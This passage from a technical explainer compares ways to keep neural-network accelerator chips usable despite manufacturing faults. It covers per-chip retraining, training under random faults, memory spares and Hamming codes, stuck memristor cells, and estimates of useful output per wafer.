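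Sadi and Guin object that pruning with retraining preserves accuracy only if the pruned weights are small, but a faulty PE may handle large ones. The speech recogniser's result weakens this objection, because a random half of the PEs would handle about half of the large weights.

### A training run for every chip

The total retraining time is the number of faulty chips times the epochs per chip times the length of an epoch. In *eFAT*, Hanif and Shafique measured epoch length on a single RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. An epoch took 13.9 seconds for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and about 150 minutes for the larger VGG16 on ImageNet. One epoch for each of 1,000 chips therefore takes less than four GPU-hours for VGG11 and about 2,500 for VGG16. At 25 epochs per chip, retraining VGG16 for all 1,000 chips would take about seven years on that card.

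Only chips with faults need retraining. On the hypothetical 814 mm² die, 18% of arrays have at least one faulty PE in the mature process and 64% in the immature one. Retraining VGG16 for one epoch for each faulty chip therefore takes about 450 GPU-hours per 1,000 chips made in the mature process and about 1,600 in the immature one.

Retraining a large language model for each faulty chip would take too much computing time to be practical. Tyagi and colleagues mention that Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights on 16,000 H100 GPUs. In 54 days, a cluster of that size provides 20.7 million GPU-hours. Retraining with 1% of that would take about 207,000 GPU-hours for each faulty chip, but a chip running continuously for five years provides only 44,000. A model of this size also runs on several chips at once, so replacing any one of them could mean retraining the model again.

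### Setting the number of epochs for each chip

A maker can reduce the total amount of retraining by giving each chip only as much as it needs. In *Reduce*, Hanif and Shafique (2023) first measure how many epochs a network needs at different fault rates to reach the customer's accuracy target, repeating each measurement with five random fault maps. The software then uses the resulting curve to set the number of epochs for each chip. For example, if the network needs two epochs at a fault rate of 10% and six at 20%, a chip with 12.5% of its PEs faulty gets three.

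Retraining for the average number of epochs across the five measurements leaves some networks short of the target, so the paper recommends using the maximum. The maximum may still be too few, so the maker has to test each retrained network. If all fault maps with the same fault rate come from the same random process, the next chip has up to a one in six chance of needing more epochs than any of the five measured.

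Hanif and Shafique tested the method on VGG11 with 100 simulated chips, each with a 256 × 256 array, and an accuracy target of 91% on CIFAR-10. It produced more accurate networks with less training than giving every chip the same number of epochs. They chart the reduction in training and call it significant, but do not give a percentage.

Measuring the curve also takes time. Ten fault rates with five maps each would require 50 training runs before the first chip gets its network, so the method suits large batches.

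The fault rates in the *eFAT* version of this test averaged 10%, or about 6,550 faulty PEs per array. Random manufacturing defects cause far fewer. Hanif and Shafique found that very little retraining restores the lost accuracy at low fault rates, so most real chips probably need one epoch or none.

### One network for several chips

*eFAT* also tries to retrain once for two chips. It merges their fault maps and sets to zero every weight that either chip would lose. Both chips can then run the same network, although each loses some weights it could have used.

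If a PE is faulty with probability a on one chip and b on the other, independently, the fault rate of the merged map is

a + b − ab

Two fault maps with fault rates of 5% each merge into one with a rate of 9.75% if they overlap only by chance. Hanif and Shafique found that the amount of retraining rises roughly exponentially with the fault rate. If a network needs two epochs at 5% and five at 9.75%, retraining once for the merged map takes five epochs, while retraining for each chip separately takes four in total. They conclude that merging saves retraining only if the maps overlap more than they would by chance. If the two chips shared 60% of their faults, the merged rate would be only 7%.

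The software therefore sorts the maps by fault rate and compares each one with several randomly chosen others. It picks the partner that gives the lowest merged fault rate and merges the two only if the curve predicts a saving. An earlier method that paired maps at random did worse than retraining each chip separately.

When faults are placed randomly, searching for a good partner map to merge helps little. Two independent maps with 10% fault rates share about 655 faulty PEs, and this number varies by only about 23 from pair to pair. The merged rate is therefore close to 19% whichever partner the software picks. Most of *eFAT*'s saving in these tests probably came from adjusting the number of epochs. Merging would be more useful if a systematic defect affected the same PEs on many chips.

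At realistic fault rates, however, merging fault maps can save training runs even when the maps don't overlap. In the immature process, 1,000 of the imaginary dies have about 1,000 faulty PEs between them. Merging all 1,000 maps gives a fault rate of about 1.5%, well below the 25% at which Zhang and colleagues' speech and digit recognisers kept their accuracy even without retraining. A single training run could replace about 640 separate ones. The merged network would suit only that batch, though, because a new chip's faults would rarely fall on the same PEs.

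### Training with the fault in place

Retraining can also keep the faulty PEs in use. The software reproduces the fault in every calculation during training, which adjusts the other weights to offset the errors. If a stuck bit turns a weight of 3 into 11, as in the earlier 2 × 2 array, training can lower other weights to compensate. This works best for small or predictable errors. If a stuck bit adds a billion to a running sum, adjusting the other weights can't make up for it.

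Sadi and Guin propose this kind of training for PEs with non-critical faults, which affect only the lowest output bits. The software trains the network with the errors included and checks whether it reaches the target accuracy. If not, it lowers the allowed share of faulty PEs and tries again. The chip later switches off enough faulty PEs to stay within the limit. Training should let the network tolerate more faulty PEs, so the chip can keep more of them running. However, the published procedure checks accuracy on the training data, which is usually higher than accuracy on new inputs. It may therefore approve a network that misses the target in use.

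The chip could also do the retraining itself, as in one system that Liu and colleagues mention, so that its real faults affect the calculations. But the calculations that update the weights would then be faulty too. Tyagi and colleagues point out that an error in a weight update stays in the network, unlike an error in a layer's output, which disappears after use. In 7,664 simulated training runs, language models tolerated infrequent faults, but faults in some circuits and number formats made training fail even at moderate rates. Sadi and Guin avoid this by switching off all faulty PEs while a chip is training.

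For language models, training a small addition to the network may be enough. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096 have about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the layer's 16.8 million. Training only the added weights consistently improved the models' predictions under simulated analog noise.

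That method was designed for noise and limited precision, but it could also work well for broken PEs. On a 256 × 256 array, one faulty PE handles 256 of this layer's weights, which connect 16 inputs to 16 outputs. Two thin matrices of the size above can reproduce any change confined to 16 inputs and 16 outputs, so they could replace the lost weights exactly. The software would only have to keep the added weights off the faulty PE.

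### Training for random faults

A network retrained for one chip may be useless on another. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, measured this for weight memories that run at too low a voltage. Some memory cells then fail, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip but stays largely the same on each one. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights, either on one fixed pattern of wrong bits or on a new random pattern at every step:

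| Trained on | Tested on | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern, 2.5% of bits | The same pattern | 7.4% |
| One fixed pattern, 2.5% of bits | Random patterns, 2.5% of bits | 61.6% |
| Random patterns, 1.5% of bits | Real chip 1, about 2.75% of bits | 9.4% |
| Random patterns, 1.5% of bits | Real chip 2, about 1.08% of bits | 9.0% |

Without bit errors, an ordinary version of the classifier misclassified 4.3% of inputs. Training on random patterns of bit errors reduced accuracy somewhat, but the trained network also tolerated the errors on both real chips, even though those on the second chip lined up along columns. The same network can therefore run on many chips without measuring each chip's fault map.

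A network trained on a fixed pattern of errors can also get worse when some of those errors disappear. In one test, removing more than half of the wrong bits raised the share of wrong answers from 7.9% to 14.1%, apparently because the network had come to depend on the bit errors. A chip whose faults come and go with voltage or temperature could cause the same problem.

These experiments also limited the size of the weights during training, which made the network rely on more of them. With 1% of bits wrong, this alone cut wrong answers from 32% to 9%, and adding random errors during training lowered that figure to 7.4%.

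### Language models trained under random faults

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (October 2026), McCourt, Fiete and Chuang applied random-fault training to language models. They aimed to save energy by running chips at voltages too low for perfectly reliable arithmetic.

The proposed chip detects its own errors by also doing each calculation with remainders. Suppose it multiplies 12 by 10 and takes remainders after division by 7. The remainders of 12 and 10 are 5 and 3, whose product, 15, has a remainder of 1. The correct result, 120, also has a remainder of 1. If an error turns 120 into 184, the remainder is 2, and the chip detects the mismatch. It checks the remainders after every four multiplications. If the check fails, it discards those four products and continues with the previous sum. In an example with 12-bit numbers, carrying the remainders adds only a few per cent to the arithmetic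 circuits.

The experiments simulated the result of these checks by setting random blocks of four numbers to zero in the matrix multiplications. The software zeroed each block with probability p and chose new blocks each time the model processed a sequence of text. McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of models with 7.9 million to 930 million weights, using 17 values of p from 0 to 0.2. They call a model fault-hardened if it is trained with the same faults that will occur in use.

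To measure how much capacity a fault-hardened model loses, researchers estimated how large an ordinary model on perfect hardware would have to be to predict text equally well. If the fault-hardened model has N weights and the ordinary model has η, then η/N is the share of the fault-hardened model's capacity that is useful.

An ordinary model's error falls with size in a regular way. The part of the error that depends on size is exp(α₀ − α₁n), where n is the logarithm of N divided by a fixed reference size. For fault-hardened models, McCourt and colleagues needed an extra term, exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), and all three coefficients vary with p. Setting the two errors equal gives

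ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ depend on the α's. This is a parabola with its lowest point at n = c₁/(2c₂). As models grow, useful capacity first falls and then recovers.

McCourt and colleagues had expected capacity to keep falling if models tolerated faults only by storing several copies of the same information. They take the recovery as a sign that the models learn something closer to an efficient error-correcting code, in which redundancy stays a fixed share of the whole. They conjecture that, below some fault rate, useful capacity stays above zero however large the model gets.

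The experiments cannot settle this, because the largest model had fewer than a billion weights. The parabola cannot continue forever, since it would eventually make a model on faulty hardware better than an equally large one on perfect hardware. Capacity could level off or collapse, and either would fit the data. McCourt and colleagues estimate that testing models with about 100 billion weights would take around 100 million GPU-hours. Fault-hardened models also need more training data as p rises. All the faults were simulated, and they affected only the main matrix multiplications.

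### From random faults to fixed defects

Unlike these faults, a manufacturing defect stays in one place. McCourt and colleagues consider their task harder than adapting a model to the fixed flaws of one device, since their model has to cope with many different faults. Their task is easier in another way, because the hardware catches every error and replaces it with a harmless gap. The experiments therefore don't cover stuck wires on a chip without such checks.

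If the chip does have the checks, or a bypass around each faulty PE, the results are encouraging. The simulation kept the same blocks switched off throughout each sequence of text, so the model processed every sequence as if on a chip with fixed faults. Its average performance over many sequences should therefore resemble the average over many chips with randomly placed gaps. But a chip maker also needs to know how the worst chips perform, which an average can hide. The experiments also did not test the pattern caused by a faulty PE, which removes weights at regular intervals in every layer.

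Fault-hardening has one clear benefit for fixed defects, which is that the model should depend less on any single weight. Ordinary language models depend on a handful of unusually important weights, and losing one can reduce their output to nonsense. If a model has five such weights, a random faulty PE on a 256 × 256 array handles one of them on about one chip in 13,000. For a chip with one known faulty PE, though, assigning the important weights to other PEs takes much less work than fault-hardening the model. Training a model to tolerate faults in several per cent of its calculations makes more sense for low-voltage chips than for ordinary manufacturing defects.

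### Certification and customers' own networks

Retraining for each chip also leaves the maker with many versions of the same network. Two devices of the same model could then classify the same picture differently, and engineers would need the right version to reproduce a customer's problem. Computing power is a smaller problem for a network like VGG16. If a company had 10,000 faulty chips and updated the network every month, retraining for one epoch per chip would take 25,000 GPU-hours a month, or about 34 graphics cards running continuously.

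In safety-critical products, each version may also need approval. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars, where a modified network must pass a series of certification tests that take considerable time and money. They add that nobody can guarantee in advance that retraining will restore the accuracy for every possible fault map. Measuring the accuracy again may not be enough, because a retrained network can score the same as the original and still fail on pictures that the original got right. If it newly fails on 1% of pictures and newly succeeds on another 1%, the score does not change.

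Training for random faults in advance would require only one certification for all chips, and merging fault maps would require one per batch. Neither helps a company that wants to keep a network it has already approved. *ESupNNet* (2026), which deals with transient faults, makes the same objection to fault-aware training, that it prevents a trained and validated network from being used directly.

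The objection to retraining is strongest for chips that run other people's networks. Quan, Fouda and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Stuck-At Fault Mitigation for ReRAM-Based Deep Learning Accelerators*, note that retraining may be unacceptable because it requires the training data. A customer who rents a chip in a data centre may not want to share those data, or may have downloaded the network without them. The operator may also move the customer's work between chips at any time. Retraining suits a company, such as a maker of security cameras, that owns the network and the data and installs the network on its own devices. A company selling general-purpose accelerators needs a remedy that works for networks it has never seen.

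## Repairing memory and analog arrays

Chip makers have long handled memory faults with methods that work for any network. They build in spare rows and columns to replace defective ones, and add error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits with each number so the chip can find and correct a wrong bit. Most studies of faulty PEs therefore leave memory out. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) gives the usual reason, which is that codes protect memory fairly easily, while arithmetic circuits typically need full duplication.

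### Spare rows and columns

A memory is a grid of one-bit cells. To read a number, the chip sends an address, which selects a row. If testing shows that a row is bad, the maker permanently records its address, and the memory redirects every request for that row to a spare. Data for other rows don't pass through the bad row, so the repair needs much less wiring than in a systolic array.

Suppose a 4 × 4 memory has one spare row and one spare column. Two cells in row 2 are faulty, and so is the cell in row 3, column 3. The spare row replaces row 2 and the spare column replaces column 3, which repairs all three faults. If the three faulty cells lay on the diagonal instead, no row or column would contain two of them, so two spares would not be enough.

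Spares can greatly increase yield. If buffers take up 30% of the imaginary 814 mm² die, they average 1.2 defects in the immature process, and only about 30% of chips have flawless buffers. Suppose the maker divides the memory into 64 blocks with one spare row each, and every defect damages a single row. The buffers are then repairable unless two defects land in the same block, so about 99% of chips have usable buffers.

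Manufacturers of DRAM, the main memory outside the accelerator, keep secret how many spares they include. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) cites several studies for the claim that DRAM now has too many errors for spares alone to handle, so manufacturers also need error-correcting codes on the memory die.

### Error-correcting codes

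The Hamming code protects four data bits with three check bits, which sit at positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word. The data bits take positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. When the memory reads a word, it adds up the numbers of the failed checks, and the total is the position of the wrong bit.

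The data 1011, for example, become the word 0110011:

| State of the memory | Word it reads | Failed checks | Bit it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0110011 | None | None |
| Position 6 stuck at 0 | 0110001 | 2 and 4 | 6 (right) |
| Position 6 stuck at 0, position 3 flipped by a cosmic ray | 0100001 | 1 and 4 | 5 (wrong) |

The code can correct one wrong bit per word, and the stuck bit uses up that capacity whenever it differs from the correct value, which is about half of the time. If a transient fault then flips another bit in the same word, the memory "corrects" a good bit and, in this example, returns 0101, with three of the four data bits wrong. Many memories add another check bit covering the whole word, which lets them detect a double error but not correct it.

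Hosseini, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerating Defects in Low-Power Neural Network Accelerators Via Retraining-Free Weight Approximation*, add that correcting the same stuck bit at every read takes time and energy. It therefore makes sense to use spares for faults found at the factory and keep the code for transient ones. The code's circuits can also fail. In the simulations in *Who Checks the Checker?* (2026), a fault in the circuit that computes the check bits caused some uncorrectable errors.

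For k data bits, r check bits must be able to point to any of the k + r positions or report no error, so

2^r ≥ k + r + 1

A 16-bit word needs five check bits, or 31% more memory, and a 64-bit word needs seven, or 11%. Longer words need proportionally less extra memory but are more likely to contain two faults.

### Memory faults at low voltage

Lowering a memory's supply voltage saves energy, because the energy of each read or write grows with the square of the voltage. But manufacturing leaves small differences between transistors, so the weakest memory cells stop working below a certain voltage. The same cells fail every time at a given voltage, which gives the chip a fixed fault map at that voltage. These cells work again when the voltage rises.

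Stutz and colleagues dealt with such faults by training the network to tolerate them. Toca-Díaz, Hernández Palacios and colleagues (2024), in *Flip-and-Patch*, changed the hardware instead. They worked on activation memory, which holds the outputs of one layer until the next layer needs them. Their fault map came from measurements on a real chip, an FPGA with a safe minimum of 0.6 V, and they applied it to simulations of ten image classifiers that store each activation in 16 bits:

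| Supply voltage | Activations with a faulty bit |
|---|---|
| 0.58 V | 0.005% |
| 0.56 V | 0.107% |
| 0.54 V | 0.904% |

At 0.54 V, the networks kept on average only 32.5% of their normal accuracy. With an error-correcting code on every activation, they still lost almost half of their normal accuracy.

Nearly all the damage came from faults in the upper eight bits. If an activation's faults are all in that half, the memory stores its bits in reverse order, which moves the faults to the low-order end. In an 8-bit example, a cell stuck at 1 holds the bit worth 8 and turns −2.125 into −10.125. With the order reversed, the same cell holds the bit worth 0.25, and the result is −2.375. About one activation in 25,000 has faults in both halves. The chip keeps correct copies of these activations in a 2.5-kilobyte memory at a safe voltage.

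With both measures, all ten networks recovered nearly their full accuracy, and none ran more than 0.05% slower. The method needs no retraining, but it needs two control bits per activation, which the maker sets after testing, and it makes the activation memory 15.4% larger.

In return, the memory uses 10.5% less energy than an ordinary one at 0.6 V and 46.6% less than one at the normal 0.9 V. Most of the second saving comes from lowering the voltage to 0.6 V, which causes no faults and saves about 40% by itself. A maker would have to decide whether the further 10.5% is worth the extra area.

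### Weights stored as conductances

An analog array combines memory and arithmetic. At each crossing of a row wire and a column wire is a memristor, a device whose conductance (how easily it lets current through) the chip can set and later change. The conductance represents a weight and the voltage on the row represents an input. The current through the device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add up by themselves. Column j therefore delivers

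Iⱼ = V₁G₁ⱼ + V₂G₂ⱼ + …

which is the sum of products that a column of PEs would compute, without any fetching of weights.

Some cells do not respond to programming. A cell that is stuck off has almost zero conductance, and one that is stuck on stays at maximum conductance. Choi, Bezugam and colleagues, in *Wafer-scale fabrication of memristive passive crossbar circuits for brain-scale neuromorphic computing* (2025), trace many stuck-on cells to sharp ridges along the edges of the lower wires, which concentrate the electric field until the cell breaks down. Stuck-off cells often result from voltage lost along the wires, which leaves too little to activate the cell.

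They sank the lower wires into trenches to reduce the ridges, and changed the shape of the wires to reduce the voltage loss. In 32 × 32 arrays, 22% to 29% of the cells failed with only one of these improvements, and 1.6% failed with both. They made one array of each kind, so the exact figures could be partly due to chance.

Two other recent projects, *Li‐Well ZnO Memtransistors* and *Large-scale crossbar arrays based on three-terminal MoS2 memtransistors*, built arrays from devices with a third terminal. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Free Analog Computing with Imperfect Hardware*, deliberately chose a worn chip that had been running for four years. The measured fault rates are:

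| Fabricated array | Cells that do not work |
|---|---|
| *Li‐Well ZnO Memtransistors*, 21 × 21 | 0.7% |
| Choi and colleagues, one 32 × 32 array | 1.6% |
| Choi and colleagues, average over a 4-inch wafer | About 5% |
| Xu and colleagues, 64 × 64 arrays after four years | About 5% |
| *Large-scale crossbar arrays based on three-terminal MoS2 memtransistors* | Less than 8% |

Defect rates varied just as much in older arrays. *Nonideality-Aware Training for Accurate and Robust Low-Power Memristive Neural Networks* (2021) classed 10.1% of the devices in a 128 × 64 array as stuck, while *4K-memristor analog-grade passive crossbar circuit* reported that almost 99% of the devices in its 64 × 64 array worked.

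Even the lowest of these rates is more than 2,000 times the 0.0003% of PEs that random defects would damage on the imaginary die in the mature process. At 5%, a 64 × 64 array has about 205 bad cells, so a maker can't just discard imperfect arrays.

Such rates destroy accuracy if each cell stores a single bit of a weight. In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, ResNet-18 with 16-bit weights fell from 64.9% accuracy to 4.1% when 0.1% of the cells were stuck. They compensate by adjusting the working bits. If the bit worth 64 is stuck at 0, a weight of 76 becomes 12, but the software can set all the lower bits to 1 and store 63 instead.

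### Two cells per weight

Conductance cannot be negative, so analog arrays usually store each weight as the difference between two cells, G⁺ − G⁻. In *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, Trejo Pizzo (2025) presents an unbuilt chip design and argues that using two cells also protects against faults. If one cell sticks, the chip can reprogram the other to restore the difference. A weight is lost only if both cells stick, so a cell fault rate of p gives a weight fault rate of p². With 1% of cells stuck, 0.01% of weights would fail.

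But reprogramming the other cell doesn't always work. Suppose conductances range from 0 to 1, and the chip stores a weight of 0.3 as G⁺ = 0.3 and G⁻ = 0:

| Fault | Weight at first | Best weight after reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| G⁺ stuck on | 1 | 0.3, with G⁻ = 0.7 |
| G⁺ stuck off | 0 | 0 |
| G⁻ stuck on | −0.7 | 0, with G⁺ = 1 |
| G⁻ stuck off | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A positive weight is out of reach if G⁺ is stuck off or G⁻ is stuck on. For a negative weight, it is the other way round. If a cell is stuck off with probability u and stuck on with probability v, then p = u + v, and the probability that exactly one cell is stuck in a way that the other cannot correct is

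u(1 − p) + v(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

Adding the p² for two stuck cells, which almost always give the wrong value, brings the total to p. The rate of wrong weights is therefore about the same as the rate of stuck cells:

| Definition of a failed weight | Rate | 1% of cells stuck | 5% of cells stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cell is stuck | 1 − (1 − p)² | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| The correct value is out of reach | p | 1% | 5% |
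| Both cells are stuck | p² | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Trejo Pizzo acknowledges that the second cell can compensate only "over the achievable range", but the squared rate does not account for this limit. The rate is correct only if a weight counts as working whenever one of its cells can still be adjusted, even if the weight has the wrong value. The two cells must also fail independently, although neighbouring cells may well fail together.

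Pairs limit the damage because the worst result of one stuck cell, after reprogramming, is a weight of zero, as if the software had pruned it. Pruning experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can often tolerate this. A calculation that needs every weight to be right is much more sensitive to faults. When Xu and colleagues simulated a fixed 64 × 64 matrix stored in 8,192 cells, a single stuck cell caused an error 13 times their limit.

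### Spare columns

A maker can also give each tile of an analog array some spare columns. Suppose the tile needs M columns of N weights each and has r spares. If a weight fails with probability q, independently of the others, a column contains at least one failed weight with probability

c = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The tile works if at most r of its M + r columns are bad. The chance of exactly k bad columns is the number of ways to choose them, C(M + r, k), times the probability of each choice. Adding up the acceptable cases gives the tile yield:

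Y = Σ C(M + r, k) · cᵏ · (1 − c)^(M+r−k), summed from k = 0 to r

Trejo Pizzo gives a similar formula with M in place of M + r, which leaves out faults in the spares. The difference is small when there are few spares.

For a tile of 64 × 64 weights with 1% of cells stuck, the yield under the generous definition, q = p², is:

| Spare columns | Tiles that work | Chips with 1,000 tiles that work |
|---|---|---|
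| 0 | 66% | Practically none |
| 1 | 93.5% | Practically none |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 92% |

If a weight counts as failed whenever it cannot be set to its correct value, q is 1% and 47% of the columns are bad. The tile would need 58 spares to have 64 good columns on average. Spare columns are therefore a poor remedy for scattered stuck cells, unless the network can tolerate some wrong weights in every column. They are better suited to a broken wire or a faulty readout circuit, which disables a whole column.

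### Choosing weights that fit the stuck cells

Another option is to store the whole matrix several times and average the results. In simulations by *XBTorch* (2026) with 20% of the cells stuck, six copies raised a network's accuracy from less than 40% to more than 80% but took six times as many cells.

Xu and colleagues found a more efficient method, which represents a matrix as the product of two others. Many pairs of matrices give the same product, so software can look for a pair that already has the right values at the stuck cells. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the upper-left cell of the first array is stuck at 0. Storing the matrix directly in that array would turn the 1 into a 0. But the matrix is also the product of a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and one with rows (3, 4) and (1, 2). The first of these needs a 0 in the upper-left corner, so the stuck cell causes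 no error.

They tested this on their worn chip with a 32 × 32 matrix from the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Compared with paired cells, the method raised the squared correlation between measured and correct outputs from 0.964 to 0.999 and used 2,176 cells instead of 4,096. In a wireless receiver, the share of wrong bits fell from 5.2% to 0.09%, close to the 0.05% of a digital receiver. The often-quoted tolerance of 39% stuck cells comes from a simulation.

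Part of the saving in cells comes from the Fourier matrix, whose rows mirror each other and so allow narrower factors. By Xu and colleagues' formula, an arbitrary square matrix would need as many cells as direct storage in pairs. Signals also have to pass through two arrays, which adds an estimated 16% to the delay. The method needs a fault map and a new calculation for each chip but no training data, so it also suits networks that customers supply.

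Where retraining is possible, the network can adapt to the stuck cells. Trejo Pizzo proposes training with the chip in the loop, so that the real array computes the outputs and its faults contribute to the errors that training tries to reduce. *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) offers some support from simulations. With 10% or 30% of the connections in one layer stuck, the network lost much less accuracy if the faults were present during training than if they appeared afterwards.

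He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Adaptive and Superlinear-Capacity Memristor-based Associative Memory*, tested a related method on a fabricated chip with 64 × 64 arrays. They trained the network in software, using the chip's fault map to hold the weights on stuck cells at zero, and then programmed the trained weights into the chip. The network stored ten images of handwritten digits. When they flipped 10% of the pixels, the chip restored the images in five steps with no noticeable errors. With half of the devices stuck, the method could store three times as many images as the best earlier method, which ignored the faults during training.

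## Comparing the options by yield, area, speed and accuracy

Switching off cores reduces speed, spares take up area, and pruning can lower accuracy. A maker can compare these remedies by how much useful computing each gets out of one wafer.

### Useful output per wafer

Suppose a remedy adds hardware that enlarges the die by a fraction a. (In the yield formulas, a was the clustering parameter.) The wafer then holds fewer dies by a factor of 1 + a, and each die has AD(1 + a) defects on average. The remedy's coverage, c, is the share of the die area in which it can tolerate a defect, so only a share 1 − c of the defects are fatal. By the Poisson formula, a die escapes fatal defects with probability exp(−AD(1 + a)(1 − c)). If the chips run at a fraction t of full speed, the useful output per wafer is

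G = t · exp(−AD(1 + a)(1 − c)) / (1 + a)

A value of 1 means the output of a wafer of the original dies without a single defect.

The formula holds only if defects are spread evenly, the added hardware is as well protected as the rest of the die, and no chip has more faults than it can repair, such as 13 bad cores with only 12 spares. Some cost models, such as *CATCH* (2025), also include a critical-area ratio, but it isn't needed here because D already excludes harmless defects.

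### Four remedies on one die

The table applies the formula to the 814 mm² die, with AD = 0.81 in the mature process and 4.07 in the immature one. The inputs are illustrative. The retained speed for core disabling is the fraction of cores enabled on the H100, 132 out of 144. The extra area for pruning assumes that the 9% bypass overhead applies to an array that fills a quarter of the die. The 90% coverage and the 5% area for spares are guesses.

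| Remedy | c | a | t | G at 0.1 defects per cm² | G at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard every faulty die | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Disable faulty cores | 0.9 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Spares | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Fault-aware pruning | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

With core disabling in the mature process, 10% of the average 0.81 defects per die are fatal, so 92% of dies survive. Multiplying that by 132/144 gives 0.85. A wafer with room for 72 dies therefore yields the equivalent of 61 perfect chips, compared with 32 if the maker discards every faulty die.

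Defect clustering doesn't change the ranking of the options. With a clustering parameter of 2, discarding gives 0.51 in the mature process and pruning gives 0.57, while the figures for core disabling and spares hardly change. In the immature process, discarding rises to 0.11 and pruning to 0.15, still far below the 0.63 for core disabling and 0.65 for spares.

### Coverage matters more than the fault rate a method survives

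Pruning looks weak here even though it tolerates by far the most faults. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks ran well with 16,384 faulty PEs, but in the mature process random defects give this array an average of only 0.2 faulty PEs, so nearly all of that tolerance goes unused. Pruning also can't help with faults in the other three-quarters of the die, which has an average of 0.61 defects.

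No remedy for the array alone could do much better. Even a perfect one that took up no area would give a G of exp(−0.61), or 0.54. Giving up four of the 256 columns gives a G of 0.53, and adding recomputing units like those of FSA gives 0.54. Both are slightly better than pruning, which needs area for a bypass in every PE.

Without extra area or loss of speed, output depends on coverage as follows:

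| Coverage | G at 0.1 defects per cm² | G at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Each additional 10 percentage points of coverage multiplies the output by 1.08 in the mature process and by 1.5 in the immature one.

The coverage a maker can reach depends on what else is on the die. Jouppi and colleagues published a floor plan of the first TPU in which data buffers take up 37% of the die, computing circuits 30% (including the matrix unit, which takes up a quarter of the die), and input and output circuits 10%. Control logic and other areas make up the rest. The chip dates from 2015, and later accelerators may divide the area differently.

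On a die with these proportions, repairing the buffers does more good than repairing the array. Ignoring the small area of the spare rows, the results are:

| Protected parts | Coverage | G at 0.1 defects per cm² | G at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array, by pruning | 25% | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Buffers, by spare rows | 37% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Both | 62% | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Since makers routinely repair memory anyway, the fair measure of pruning's benefit is the step from 0.60 to 0.71.

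The first table is also a little unfair to pruning, because the 90% coverage for spares includes buffers and other blocks that pruning doesn't repair. If the maker repairs the buffers in every case, a spare row or column of PEs gives 0.70, pruning 0.71 and recomputing units 0.73. These differences between methods for the array are small compared with the effect of protecting more of the die.

Reaching 90% would be hard on the first TPU's layout because the maker would have to protect everything except the input and output circuits. The figure is uncertain for GPUs too. At the upper end of Cerebras's estimate, half of the chip lies outside the cores. If that half had no protection, disabling cores would give a yield of only 0.61 in the mature process and 0.12 in the immature one.

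ZettaLith, the unbuilt wafer-sized design, is an extreme example of designing one part of a chip to tolerate many faults. Each of its arrays has 16 spare columns for 8,192 active ones, which adds only 0.2% to the array. Silverbrook calculates that a die with 384 such arrays could tolerate up to 2,014 random defects per cm² without losing speed. This calculation, which divides the total number of spares by the area, assumes that every array has exactly 16 faults. With random variation at that density, about 43% of the arrays would have more than 16 faults, so practically no die would work.

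A density of about 750 defects per cm² is more realistic, because about 93% of dies would then have enough spares in every array. This is still thousands of times the mature level. But if 1% of the die's roughly 3 cm² had no protection, that unprotected area would have more than 20 defects.

### The speed that a customer gets

The share of working cores is only a rough guide to how much speed a chip retains. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, measured four H100s from different parts of the world. Ordinary programs could use all 132 cores, but programs that grouped cores in fours or eights to share data could use at most 120 at once.

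They trace the loss to the way NVIDIA hides faults. The H100's cores come in pairs, with nine pairs to a cluster. Different chips have faults in different clusters, but NVIDIA wants all the chips to look the same to software, so it gives each one the same arrangement of working pairs. Some working pairs don't fit into that arrangement, so they can run independent work but cannot join a larger group.

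With 120 usable cores, t is 0.83 and G falls from 0.85 to 0.77. The effect on a particular program can be larger or smaller, because a GPU processes its work in waves. If each core takes one block of work at a time, 132 blocks need one wave on 132 cores but two on 120, which takes twice as long. With 240 blocks, the GPU needs two waves either way. Kuruppu and colleagues used this to choose the group size for FlashAttention 4, a program for one of the main calculations in language models. The program ran up to 5.3% faster than it did without groups.

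Power limits can have the opposite effect. On Wormhole, an accelerator made by Tenstorrent, Kuruppu and colleagues found that activating more cores raised throughput less than expected, because the chip had to lower its clock frequency to stay within its power limit. On such a chip, switching off 8% of the cores would probably reduce its speed by less than 8%.

### Grades and prices

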